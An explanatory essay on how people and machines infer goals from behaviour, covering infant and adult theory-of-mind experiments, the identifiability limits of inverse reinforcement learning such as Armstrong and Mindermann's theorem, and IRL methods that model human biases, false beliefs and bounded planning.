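Infants have had less opportunity than adults to learn how people behave or to consult their own minds. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested whether 80 infants could tell which of two goals an animated character preferred from how hard it was willing to work for each.

In the first experiment, the character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. For the other target it jumped the medium barrier and refused a high one. If it acts only when the reward is greater than the cost, then

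cost of low < reward of first target < cost of medium < reward of second target < cost of high

so it must value the second target more. The infants couldn't learn this by counting, because the character accepted and refused each target equally often. They then saw both targets on level ground, with the character repeatedly going to one or the other. Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them. They looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the character chose the target it had done less for, and 21.8 seconds when it chose the other.

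A higher barrier also means a longer and faster jump, so the infants might have been responding to distance or speed. Liu and colleagues replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness and then with gaps of different widths. The results went the same way, with averages of 30.9 against 27.1 seconds for the ramps and 23.1 against 17.5 for the gaps. Each result is modest, with a *p*-value just under 0.02, but three in the same direction are more convincing, particularly since the researchers preregistered their prediction for the last one.

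Ten-month-olds can't jump barriers or climb ramps like these, so if they simulate the character, they can't be reusing a plan they have carried out themselves. But they know what effort feels like from lifting their arms and keeping their balance, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants draw on that experience or on a more general understanding of physical force.

### Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning

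The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, who had worked on the food-truck study, argues in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* that our mental model of other people is roughly equivalent to a reinforcement learning model. We run the model forwards to predict what someone will do, given the beliefs and desires we think she has, and backwards to work out her beliefs and desires from what she does, which is what IRL does.

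His example is a friend who doesn't turn up for coffee. She is scatterbrained, so you suspect she lost track of time. Then you remember that the café has another branch next to her office, and realise she is probably waiting for you there. The first explanation was adequate, but you kept looking for others and comparing them, as Bayes' rule would require.

This is a claim about what people compute. Jara-Ettinger can make it without holding that the brain uses the same procedures as the software, and he points out that running these models backwards takes a great deal of computation.

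He also thinks that existing IRL methods represent minds too crudely. They usually represent a desire as a number for each state of the world, which doesn't show where the reward comes from or what it would be in a new situation. Someone buying coffee may want the coffee, the company, or both, and may have chosen a worse café because she has a meeting soon. She may like coffee with sugar but neither on its own, or like coffee and milk separately but dislike them together. Researchers also disagree about what the reward function corresponds to in a person, and different models have treated it as a goal, a desire or an intention that applies only in one context.

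If Jara-Ettinger is right, people already do a version of IRL successfully, which supports Shah's view that IRL could in time match them. But it also makes Shah's explanation of their success less necessary. A machine can assume that people are roughly rational without having a mind like theirs, and many existing algorithms do.

### People make mistakes, and observers know it

It seems odd to suggest that we understand one another by assuming rationality, since everyone knows that people lock themselves out of their houses, lose chess games they were trying to win and start papers too late.

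One reply is that the assumption can be useful without being accurate. Baker and colleagues note that people may plan routes quite well, so assuming near-perfect planning does little harm in a maze. In other areas, our idea of how people act may be cruder than the reality, as our everyday ideas about physics are. Jara-Ettinger suggests that theory of mind may succeed because it only approximates how people make choices, and so can leave out complications that rarely help with prediction.

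The only mistakes noisy rationality allows for are slips in choosing the next action, which become less likely as their consequences get worse. This fits someone who takes a wrong step and corrects it, but not someone who makes a bad plan and carries it out carefully, like the student who starts his paper two weeks too late and then works hard every day.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested what people infer from others' mistakes. Their model agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, follows that partial plan and then plans again, so it can start down a route that leads nowhere. It also sometimes takes an action it did not intend, or gets its goal wrong, as when someone misspells a word. The model observer infers the agent's goal while allowing for all of these mistakes.

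In the first experiment, an agent moved through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one animation, the agent used a key on the first of two doors leading to the red gem without collecting the other keys it could have reached, then got stuck at the second door. The 18 participants included in the analysis recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they knew it would never get there.

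The noisily rational observer got this wrong. Using the key put the red gem permanently out of reach, so the formula counted the action as evidence against that goal, and the probability shifted towards a yellow gem that the agent could reach without a key. The model with limited planning shifted towards the red gem, as people did. Its inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 across all 16 animations.

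In the second experiment, 27 participants watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it built "paer", they concluded that it was trying to spell "pear". The noisily rational observer gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with the participants' inferences.

The simpler model did slightly better than the full one when the only mistakes were wrong steps in the maze. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves and the mistake looked much like a slip. People's judgments differ most from the predictions of noisy rationality in animations where a bad plan or a confused goal has lasting effects.

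Another reason to doubt that people do the full noisily rational calculation is that it requires a value for every state the agent could reach. In a workshop version of the paper, Alanqary and colleagues point out that eight blocks have about 400,000 possible arrangements. Thinking a few steps ahead is much more plausible, both for an agent and for someone trying to understand one.

People seem able to allow for mistakes without being very aware of them. Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether a mistake had occurred in the last two animations they saw. When there was one, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% in the block task. But in the block task, participants correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time.

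Gershman and colleagues argued in 2016 that observers also allow for habits, another departure from planning. Suppose a man sets off for a party on Saturday and turns towards his office. An observer who knows that he drives there every weekday may infer that the turn was a habit, whereas one who assumes that he always acts on a plan has to infer that he wants something at the office.

Both replies keep the general approach but give the observer a better model of how people plan. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because researchers can add another kind of mistake to the model whenever it doesn't fit people's judgements. It also raises the question of how observers know which mistakes to expect.

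### Where the two explanations part

On the simulation view, observers attribute their own biases to others, and they know which mistakes to expect because they make the same ones. On the rival view, they assume that others are rational and add what they have learned about error. Both sides can agree that observers apply something like Bayes' rule and that the people they watch are imperfect planners.

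The experiments above don't settle whether an observer works backwards from actions to goals using a theory of rational action or by simulation, using his own planning process. Baker and colleagues say that their models fit either account. If the observer plans fairly rationally, both methods will give much the same results. Saxe, one of the three researchers, had argued elsewhere against simulation, which this conclusion leaves open.

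They propose measuring how observers themselves plan in a task, then testing whether this predicts how they interpret others in the same task. In the gem puzzle, for example, suppose Ann usually looks two moves ahead and Ben looks six. Both start out thinking the agent is equally likely to want the red gem or the yellow one, then watch it use its key on the first of two doors and get stuck. The figures below are invented.

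| How the observer models the agent | Chance of using the key if it wants red | Chance if it wants yellow | Belief that it wants red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, using her own planner | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Ben, using his own planner | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Either of them, using a general theory of how people err | 40% | 10% | 80% |

If observers simulate, Ann should recognise the agent's goal and Ben should miss it, because he would never have used the key that way. If they rely on a general theory, their own skill at the puzzle should make little difference. Researchers would have to compare individuals to tell which is right, because the correlations in the maze, helping and gem experiments are all based on judgements averaged over participants, which would hide any difference between Ann and Ben.

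Even a clear difference between them would be hard to interpret, because Ann may have run out of keys so often that she has learned how common this mistake is. She would then be using a theory learned from her own failures. Researchers could reduce this problem by randomly assigning half the observers to make their own moves under time pressure, which would shorten their plans, and then asking everyone to interpret the same agents. If simulation is right, the hurried group should become more forgiving of short-sighted plans. But time pressure could also make them worse at interpreting agents in general, so the researchers would need to check that the group's judgements of agents that plan well stay the same.

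A different test would be to tell observers how the agent plans. Someone with a theory can adjust it if told that an agent looks only one move ahead. There is a hint of this in the second alien experiment, where Baker and colleagues told participants that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. Participants' judgements then fitted a less reliable agent, with β at 0.5 instead of 2. But the second task was also harder, which could have had the same effect. A defender of simulation could also reply that people can imagine being more careless than they are.

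That reply brings the two views close together, and people may well combine them. Baker and colleagues themselves propose that the mental processes we use to plan our own actions can also run in reverse to explain other people's. An observer could use those processes to find an efficient route to a goal from the other person's position, then add the errors he has learned to expect.

Combining them would also save a lot of work. As Jara-Ettinger points out, current IRL methods have to consider complete descriptions of everything a person believes. People don't seem to do this. When Sally sips from a coffee cup and spits out old wine, we infer that she didn't know what was in it, without considering whether she knows that she is standing up. He thinks we assume other people's beliefs are mostly like our own and keep track only of the differences that matter.

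The same could be true of planners. An observer might expect everyone to act fairly efficiently and use his own experience to fill in the details, such as how tiring a climb is or how easily work planned for two weeks takes four. Being similar to a student would then matter little for recognising that he is trying to write a paper, but it could matter a good deal for seeing that he meant to finish it on time.

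## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what someone wants

Both accounts of how people infer goals assume that the observer has a planner before he starts watching. A machine can watch far more behaviour than any person could, so it might seem able to start without a planner and learn how people plan by watching enough.

Whether behaviour alone can reveal what someone wants is a question of identifiability, which means whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Behaviour doesn't single out a reward function even when the observer knows exactly how the person plans, though most of the remaining ambiguity is then harmless. If the observer doesn't know how the person plans, any reward function could explain the behaviour.

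### Different rewards, same behaviour

The man standing midway between two cafés loses 1 for each step he walks. If he lost 2 per step instead and planned perfectly, he would still take the same route. An observer can learn from his route which café he wants, but not how much he minds walking.

A noisily rational man's behaviour reveals slightly more about what he wants. With β, his reliability, set to 1, he takes his first step towards the café he wants 88% of the time. If he disliked walking twice as much, a wrong step would be a worse mistake and the figure would rise to 98%. An observer who knew β could detect this by counting how often he steps the right way. An observer who didn't know β couldn't tell whether the man disliked walking more or chose more carefully, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward.

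Some changes to the reward function do not change behaviour under either planner. Suppose someone hands the man £5 whenever he steps onto a certain paving square and takes it back when he steps off. He has no reason to seek or avoid the square, since he reaches the café with the same amount of money whichever way he goes.

Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that changes of this kind, called potential shaping, never alter which policies are best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the new reward function R₂ in terms of the old one, R₁:

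R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The potential Φ gives every state a number, which must be zero wherever the task ends. In the example it is 5 on the square and 0 everywhere else. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, is the present value of a reward of 1 that arrives one step later. In effect, the man pays a little interest for each step he spends on the square, which exactly offsets the advantage of having the £5 early.

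If the observer knows enough about everything else, shaping is the only ambiguity left. The economists Magnac and Thesmar proved a version of this in 2002, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) restates it for IRL. Kang's agents are noisily rational and allow for the randomness of their own later choices. If the observer knows how noisy they are, how they discount the future and how their actions change the world, then two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when one is a shaped version of the other. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, and adds that the rewards can also differ in situations the agent never reaches.

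How much this matters depends on what someone wants the reward function for. Skalse and colleagues give a simple test. Let f(R) be the behaviour that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) whatever someone wants to work out from R, such as the best route. The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In words, all the reward functions that fit the data have to give the same answer. A machine that plans the man's route down the same street passes this test, because rescaling or shaping his rewards doesn't change the best route.

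A reward that the machine infers from behaviour in one street can fail in another. Suppose the machine assigns the £5 to stepping left at the lamp post, because that has always led onto the square. If builders then move the square, the machine will still assign £5 to stepping left, but nothing will take the money back, so it may send the man past the lamp post for no reason.

Observing someone in several environments can help show what they want. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that an inferred reward can transfer to new environments, even when it isn't fully identified, if the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes. Economists often fix the reward of one action in advance instead. For instance, a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine includes the cost of a new engine, and the researcher estimates the other rewards relative to it. Kang points out that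 this doesn't rule out any preferences, since it only sets the point from which to measure them.

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, still calls identifiability central to every method that infers objectives from decisions. But the remedies above are good enough for many purposes, provided the observer is right about the planner.

### When the planner is unknown too

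Shah's example is a choice between apples and oranges. Suppose a man takes the apple. He may like apples and choose well, or he may like oranges and choose badly. With two fruits and no randomness, there are only four possible planners:

| Planner | What he takes if he prefers apples | What he takes if he prefers oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Takes what he prefers | Apple | Orange |
| Takes what he doesn't prefer | Orange | Apple |
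| Always takes the apple | Apple | Apple |
| Always takes the orange | Orange | Orange |

The apple appears twice in each column, so an observer who thinks the four planners are equally likely learns nothing about the man's taste from seeing him take it. Seeing him take it on a hundred more days wouldn't help, because every explanation that fits the first day also fits the others.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour, however complicated, is compatible with any reward function. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, and they call it trivial, because p can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Observing π also rules out a planner only if no reward function would make that planner produce π.

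More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. In the language of Bayes' rule, the observer needs to know how probable the policy would be under each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, so the observer can't compute it until he decides how probable each planner is. If he gives every conceivable planner the same weight, P(π | R) is the same for every R, because the same share of planners turns each reward function into π. Observing π then leaves his beliefs about the reward function unchanged.

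This can lead a machine to act badly. Suppose it has to hand the man a fruit, and he gains 1 from the kind he prefers and loses 1 from the other. If it always hands him an apple, it may be wrong every time, leaving him 2 worse off than the best choice would. Tossing a coin would cut the average loss to 1, and no method can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann take a general version of this result from Everitt and colleagues, which says that whatever a machine does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

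In practice, the observer may not know what the person believes either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world.

### How much the starting assumption matters

Suppose someone watches the man who starts each day midway between the cafés and steps left. The observer has no idea at first which café the man wants, and thinks he might be anti-rational, favouring worse steps exactly as strongly as a rational man would favour better ones.

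| Initial belief that the man is rational | Belief that he wants the left café, after one day | After two days | After a great many days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 73% | 79% | 80% |
| 95% | 84% | 93% | 95% |
| 100% | 88% | 98% | 100% |

The 84%, for example, is 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.12. In the top row, the observer learns nothing. In the other rows, his confidence about the café approaches but never exceeds his initial confidence that the man is rational. As he keeps watching, he becomes surer that the man tends to step left, but learns nothing about whether the man is rational.

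The observer would do better if he already knew something about what the man wants. If he knew that the man couldn't stand the café on the right, seeing the man step left every day would be good evidence that the man is rational. The observer can infer either the man's goal or the way he chooses actions to reach it, but only by starting with the other.

### Why choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help

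Many theories usually fit any set of observations, and scientists deal with this partly by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference, called Occam's razor, isn't enough to infer what someone wants from their behaviour, though it seems well suited to ruling out the idea that a man who always takes the apple loves oranges. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would print a description of it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

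An explanation here is a planner paired with a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that fit any policy, and they call these degenerate. The table shows each one applied to the student who misses his deadline.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wanted to start late and miss the deadline |
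| Fully anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hated everything he did, and did it for that reason |
| Indifferent: does the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wanted nothing |

Nobody would accept any of these, but they are all very short once someone has written down the student's policy. To see why, suppose the shortest program for his policy is 1,000,000 bits long, an invented figure that the argument doesn't depend on.

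Suppose the shortest program for the policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so any explanation that fits becomes a program for the policy once we add the code for this step, say 100 bits. The explanation must then be at least 999,900 bits long, or the resulting program would be shorter than the shortest one. We can also turn a program for the policy into a degenerate explanation by adding a little code, say 200 bits. The degenerate explanations are therefore at most 1,000,200 bits long, within 300 bits of the shortest possible explanation.

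A sensible explanation of the student has to specify which of his actions were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to make the explanation much longer. Even if it didn't, the opposite explanation would be about as short. It puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function, so the student wants the opposite of what we think he wants but plans against his own wants, and therefore behaves in exactly the same way.

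Armstrong and Mindermann's point about minus signs is weaker than it looks. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation. If writing the two minus signs took 10 bits, the sensible explanation would be about 1,000 times more probable than its opposite. Someone could design a programming language in which the opposite explanation is shorter, but in most ordinary languages leaving out a minus sign saves space.

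Halving an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length makes the degenerate explanations a much greater threat, because a sensible explanation that was 1,000 bits longer would be vastly less probable. But Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. They can't prove it without a formal definition of "sensible", and they point out that such a definition would solve most of the original problem.

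In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for things. A full explanation of someone's behaviour has to include the size of this effect, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1984, Miller found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour, which fits Shah's own impression of the two groups. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. If sensible people can agree about everything that happened but disagree about what was a mistake, then any one view of the mistakes contains information that the behaviour doesn't.

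In his introduction to a post by Armstrong on the same subject, Shah notes that the proof applies to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the techniques machine learning researchers use to keep their models simple. He still takes the proof as a sign that those techniques wouldn't be enough.

### Knowing everything a person would do

Christiano reached a similar conclusion by setting aside all the practical difficulties. He imagines a researcher who has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The researcher must use these to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, because no real system would have such a table, and he considers it wide open.

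The table would be perfect for prediction. But a machine must sometimes depart from it to do better than the student, for example by starting the paper earlier than he would, and the table doesn't show which of his actions were mistakes. Machine learning normally improves a model by comparing its predictions with what happens. That doesn't help here, because a model in which the student underestimates his work and a model in which he likes missing deadlines can both match every entry.

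Christiano also doubts that a tidy answer exists, because he thinks human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution rather than from rational choice with some noise added. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by what they want. He suspects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as describing all of human behaviour. He accepts that simple models of error work for a task like driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

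Asking the student what he wanted would not settle the question by itself, because his answer is also behaviour. The table includes that answer, which would presumably be that he wanted to finish on time, but a planner that makes him lie about his wishes would fit the table too. People often rely on such answers, and they may be the best evidence there is, but to use them the machine has to assume that people mostly tell the truth about what they want. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* mentions this kind of assumption as one that researchers could build in, for instance by treating lies about values like lies about facts.

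Looking inside the person's head might seem to avoid the problem. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, the original version of his post, Armstrong describes an agent whose inner workings are completely known. It keeps pressing one button. If an outsider presses a switch, the agent changes to a second button, and if the outsider presses the switch again, it changes back. Armstrong gives three readings of this agent:

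- It wants to press the first button, and the switch overrides its wishes, like brain surgery against its will.
- It wants to press the second button, and the switch frees it to do so, like release from tiresome social obligations.
- The switch changes which button it enjoys pressing, and the agent always does what it wants.

Knowing the whole program doesn't decide between them. The example is weaker evidence about people than about the agent, which does so little that several readers doubted it wanted anything. One compared it unfavourably to a thermostat, and another asked what a retractable pen prefers. A brain has far more structure, some of which might show which processes represent goals and which carry them out. But someone would still have to decide what kind of structure counts as a goal. Armstrong's reply to his critics gives the example of a chess program that tries hard to keep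 its bishops. The program might want to keep them, or it might want to win but overvalue bishops because it is badly written.

### How people manage without an answer

The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. Yet people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

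In an online discussion of a later interview, Shah argues that needing an assumption doesn't make it hopeless to infer what someone wants from their behaviour. Nobody can prove that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming something, such as that the future will resemble the past. People are comfortable making that assumption, and engineers would be comfortable building it into a machine. Shah thinks a reasonable assumption about how behaviour relates to wants could be just as acceptable. People's success at inferring each other's goals suggests that a good enough one exists.

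The comparison with induction holds only in part. If someone predicts the future from the wrong regularity in the past, his predictions will fail and he will find out. But he may never discover that he has assumed the wrong planner, because his predictions can still be correct. For example, if he thinks the student likes missing deadlines, he will correctly predict that the student will miss the next one.

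This also makes it harder to say that people succeed at inferring each other's goals. Correctly predicting what a friend will do doesn't show that we understand what she wants, since a perverse explanation could make the same prediction. It is better evidence if she and other people agree with our account of what she wanted. But their agreement counts as evidence only if we trust what people say about themselves, which is one of the shared assumptions. In everyday life it would be unreasonable not to trust them, but people's success supports Shah's argument only for someone who already accepts those assumptions.

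Another possibility is that people never solve this problem because it never occurs to them. The commenter who brought up the "anti-optimising" business owner doubted that this owner differed from an ordinary one in any relevant way. Someone replied that people could consider many planners but "just seize upon one", often wrongly, as when they assume that other minds are like their own. This corresponds to the bottom row of the café table, where people treat it as certain that the man is trying to get what he wants.

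If people infer goals by giving anti-rational planners no weight, a machine could easily do the same. That would rule out the possibility that someone who always takes the apple loves oranges, but it wouldn't settle what the student wants. People consider that he may have misjudged the work, but they also know of students who don't care about deadlines, so they have to decide between two planners that both seem ordinary.

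Someone else in the discussion with Shah thought the search was misconceived because no one has a true utility function to find. On this view, we describe people as having goals because it is useful. The short description "she wants coffee" helps us predict where someone will walk, what she will order and how she will react if the café is shut. The commenter was very optimistic that machines could match people at finding such descriptions. Shah agreed and saw no conflict with his own position. A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* had made a similar point using astronomy. Anyone can describe the solar system with the Earth at the centre by adding enough epicycles, the small extra circles ancient astronomers used, just as anyone can describe an agent as having some utility function. Which utility function is best depends on what the description is for.

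This answers the degenerate explanations fairly well, because they are short only in comparison with a complete record of everything a person would ever do. Someone who has seen a friend order coffee a few times and wants a rough idea of what she will do next has no such record, so "she wants whatever she does" gives him no prediction. A rough goal is much more useful to him. But usefulness for prediction doesn't distinguish the student who misjudges his work from the one who likes being late, since both descriptions are short and predict the same missed deadlines. The choice between them depends on what the description is for. If we want to help the student, it matters a great deal which description is right, and it is hard to keep saying that there is no fact of the matter.

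### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that a machine cannot work out what people want from their behaviour alone if it starts with no assumptions about how they plan, however much it observes and however powerful it is. This limits how much IRL can improve simply because computers get faster and collect more data.

The theorem doesn't show that IRL will fail, although Armstrong comes close to saying so in his post. He later told a commenter that he wanted to make IRL work, not throw it out. People face the same ambiguity, so the theorem doesn't show that machines must do worse than people. It also doesn't establish how many assumptions a machine would need or how precise they would have to be.

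Armstrong and that commenter disagreed about this. The commenter had gone into the kitchen that morning, picked up a knife and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. An anti-rational planner would imply that he wanted to stab himself, and an indifferent one that he didn't care, so he thought this single observation was enough to rule out both. He thought a few more obvious assumptions of the same kind might make IRL work.

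The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because it assumes beforehand that people don't want to stab themselves. If people planned the same way in everything they do, that one safe assumption would rule out an anti-rational planner everywhere, including in the choice between apples and oranges. But people plan better in some areas than in others. Someone can be entirely reliable with knives and hopeless with deadlines, so watching him make sandwiches, however often, won't reveal whether he wanted to finish his paper.

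Armstrong replied that ruling out particular reward functions is easy, but ruling out enough of them is much harder, because each obvious assumption still leaves a great many wrong ones. He suspected that such assumptions would look more difficult once someone wrote them out in full. Another participant raised a problem with the natural assumption that people are at least better than chance at getting what they want. If human actions were making some kind of disaster more likely for reasons nobody yet understood, a machine relying on this assumption might infer that people wanted the disaster.

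## Attempts to give IRL the assumptions that people use

If people understand each other because they make assumptions about planning, researchers can try giving a machine similar assumptions. Between 2015 and 2020, they built specific biases into their models, estimated people's mistaken beliefs, limited how far ahead the modelled person thinks, and trained neural networks to plan as a person does. Researchers later studied how much a wrong model of planning distorts the inferred goals.

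Nearly all of this work uses simulated people in small invented worlds. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains that this is because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so nobody can check whether a program has inferred it correctly. Researchers could ask the person, but interpreting the answer also requires assumptions.

### How standard IRL treats mistakes

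Most IRL programs assume noisy rationality. The popular version, maximum-entropy IRL, does this by modeling a person who collects as much reward as she can while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. The program then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable.

Suppose the man starts each day midway between two cafés and takes his first step towards the one he wants 88% of the time. Over three days, he steps left twice and right once. The probability of that record is about 9% if he wants the left café and 1% if he wants the right one, so maximum-entropy IRL infers that he wants the left one. Bayesian IRL uses the same two figures but gives each café a probability, here 88% for the left and 12% for the right. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), researchers usually prefer the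 maximum-entropy version because it copes better with large problems.

Both versions treat the step to the right as random. Shah partly defended this when he spoke to Filan on AXRP. He said that a model of a person has to give every action a reasonable probability and make better actions more likely, and that noisy rationality does both while assuming little else. But noisy rationality has trouble with repeated mistakes, and he also expected it to need more data than a model with the right biases.

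### Programming in a known bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) argues for modelling specific biases, using the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit, and so keeps making the same mistake. It presents a program that allows for two biases, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting.

A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. With *k* at 1 and the delay in days, she takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only 110/2 = $55 to her. But $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 = $3.23 to her, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 = $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 she again faces a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and she takes the $100.

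Some people foresee this, but Alice, who lives in the program's small town, doesn't. She sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes into the shop instead. Neither a simple preference for doughnuts nor one for the café explains her walk, because an identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started and she didn't go on to the café.

An example with invented figures shows how discounting explains it. A doughnut is worth 10 and the café meal 18, *k* is 1, and delay is measured in steps.

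| Where Alice is | Nearest doughnut | Café | What she heads for |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 steps away: 10/6 = 1.7 | 8 steps away: 18/9 = 2.0 | Café |
| Beside the second doughnut shop | 1 step away: 10/2 = 5.0 | 3 steps away: 18/4 = 4.5 | Doughnut |

Beth has much the same tastes but knows her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program uses Bayes' rule to work out how well each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness explains a walk. It finds that Alice either acts very randomly or failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not so much more that she could have walked past the doughnut shop. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation for her detour is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

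Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the character choose the café twice rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. The program and the participants agreed on the three most likely explanations for each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.

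The third experiment is the most informative because the participants had to infer a preference. They saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking Beth's detour on the café visit. A program that didn't model temptation would infer that this person prefers doughnuts. The program that did model it gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and 54% of the 50 participants judged that she does. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, though the usual 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14. With either margin, the participants were close to evenly split. This is still evidence against the idea that people assume someone likes best what she chooses most often, since that assumption would have produced a large majority for doughnuts.

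Agreement with human judges is the right test of Shah's claim that IRL could match people, but it doesn't show that either the judges or the program were correct. The program also did well partly because Evans and colleagues had chosen biases that fit the walks. It could not have inferred that a student misses deadlines because of the planning fallacy, since that bias was not on its list.

### Estimating what someone wrongly believes

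Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), assume less about the kind of mistake people make. They suppose that people act sensibly given their beliefs, but are wrong about what their actions will do. A driver who skids on ice may have turned the wheel correctly for a dry road.

Their method estimates these beliefs from tasks in which the goal is known, then uses them to interpret tasks in which it isn't. In the first stage, the program adjusts its estimate of the person's beliefs until the recorded actions would be nearly optimal if those beliefs were true. This requires several tasks with different goals, because in a single task any behavior would be optimal for someone who believed that every action leads straight to the goal.

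In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the reward function of a user with mistaken beliefs, but the same algorithm succeeded when given an estimate of those beliefs. A program that estimated the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first and then the rewards. Reddy and colleagues connect the program's weaker performance to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since it was given neither the user's goals nor the user's planner.

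They also tested twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most crashed often and seemed to play as though gravity were weaker than it was. The program inferred that they were acting as if the game ran more slowly than it did. To help them, it worked out where each player expected a thruster to take the craft and fired whichever one would actually take it there.

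With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They also agreed more strongly that the craft carried out their intended actions, with the average rating rising from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably make the game easier even if the program had inferred players' beliefs wrongly. The results are therefore good but indirect evidence that it inferred them correctly. The only goal the program inferred in this study was where a player wanted the craft to be a moment later, which is much less than a reward function.

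### Limiting how far ahead people plan

A person can know exactly what each action does and still fail, because thinking the whole problem through would take too long. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built this limit into their planning agent. Like the agent in Alanqary and colleagues' later experiments, theirs follows a partial plan and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

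When it plans, the agent considers possible situations one at a time. It favours those with a low value of

*f* = cost of getting there + estimated cost of going on to the goal

and picks a situation with probability proportional to exp(−*f*/γ), where γ sets how careless the search is. Suppose two situations have costs of 6 and 7. With γ at 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time, and with γ at 0.1, almost always. A random limit decides when it stops thinking. At the settings in most of the tests, that is after about 38 situations on average.

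The observer is a program called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It works as follows:

1. It creates a set of hypotheses, each with a goal, and gives them equal weight. Most of the tests used ten hypotheses for each possible goal.
2. For each hypothesis, it runs the limited planner to get a partial plan for reaching that goal.
3. When the agent moves, it compares the new situation with the one each hypothesis predicted, and multiplies the hypothesis's weight by how probable the observation was under that prediction.
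4. It extends a plan only when the agent has come to the end of it or has left it.
5. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones.
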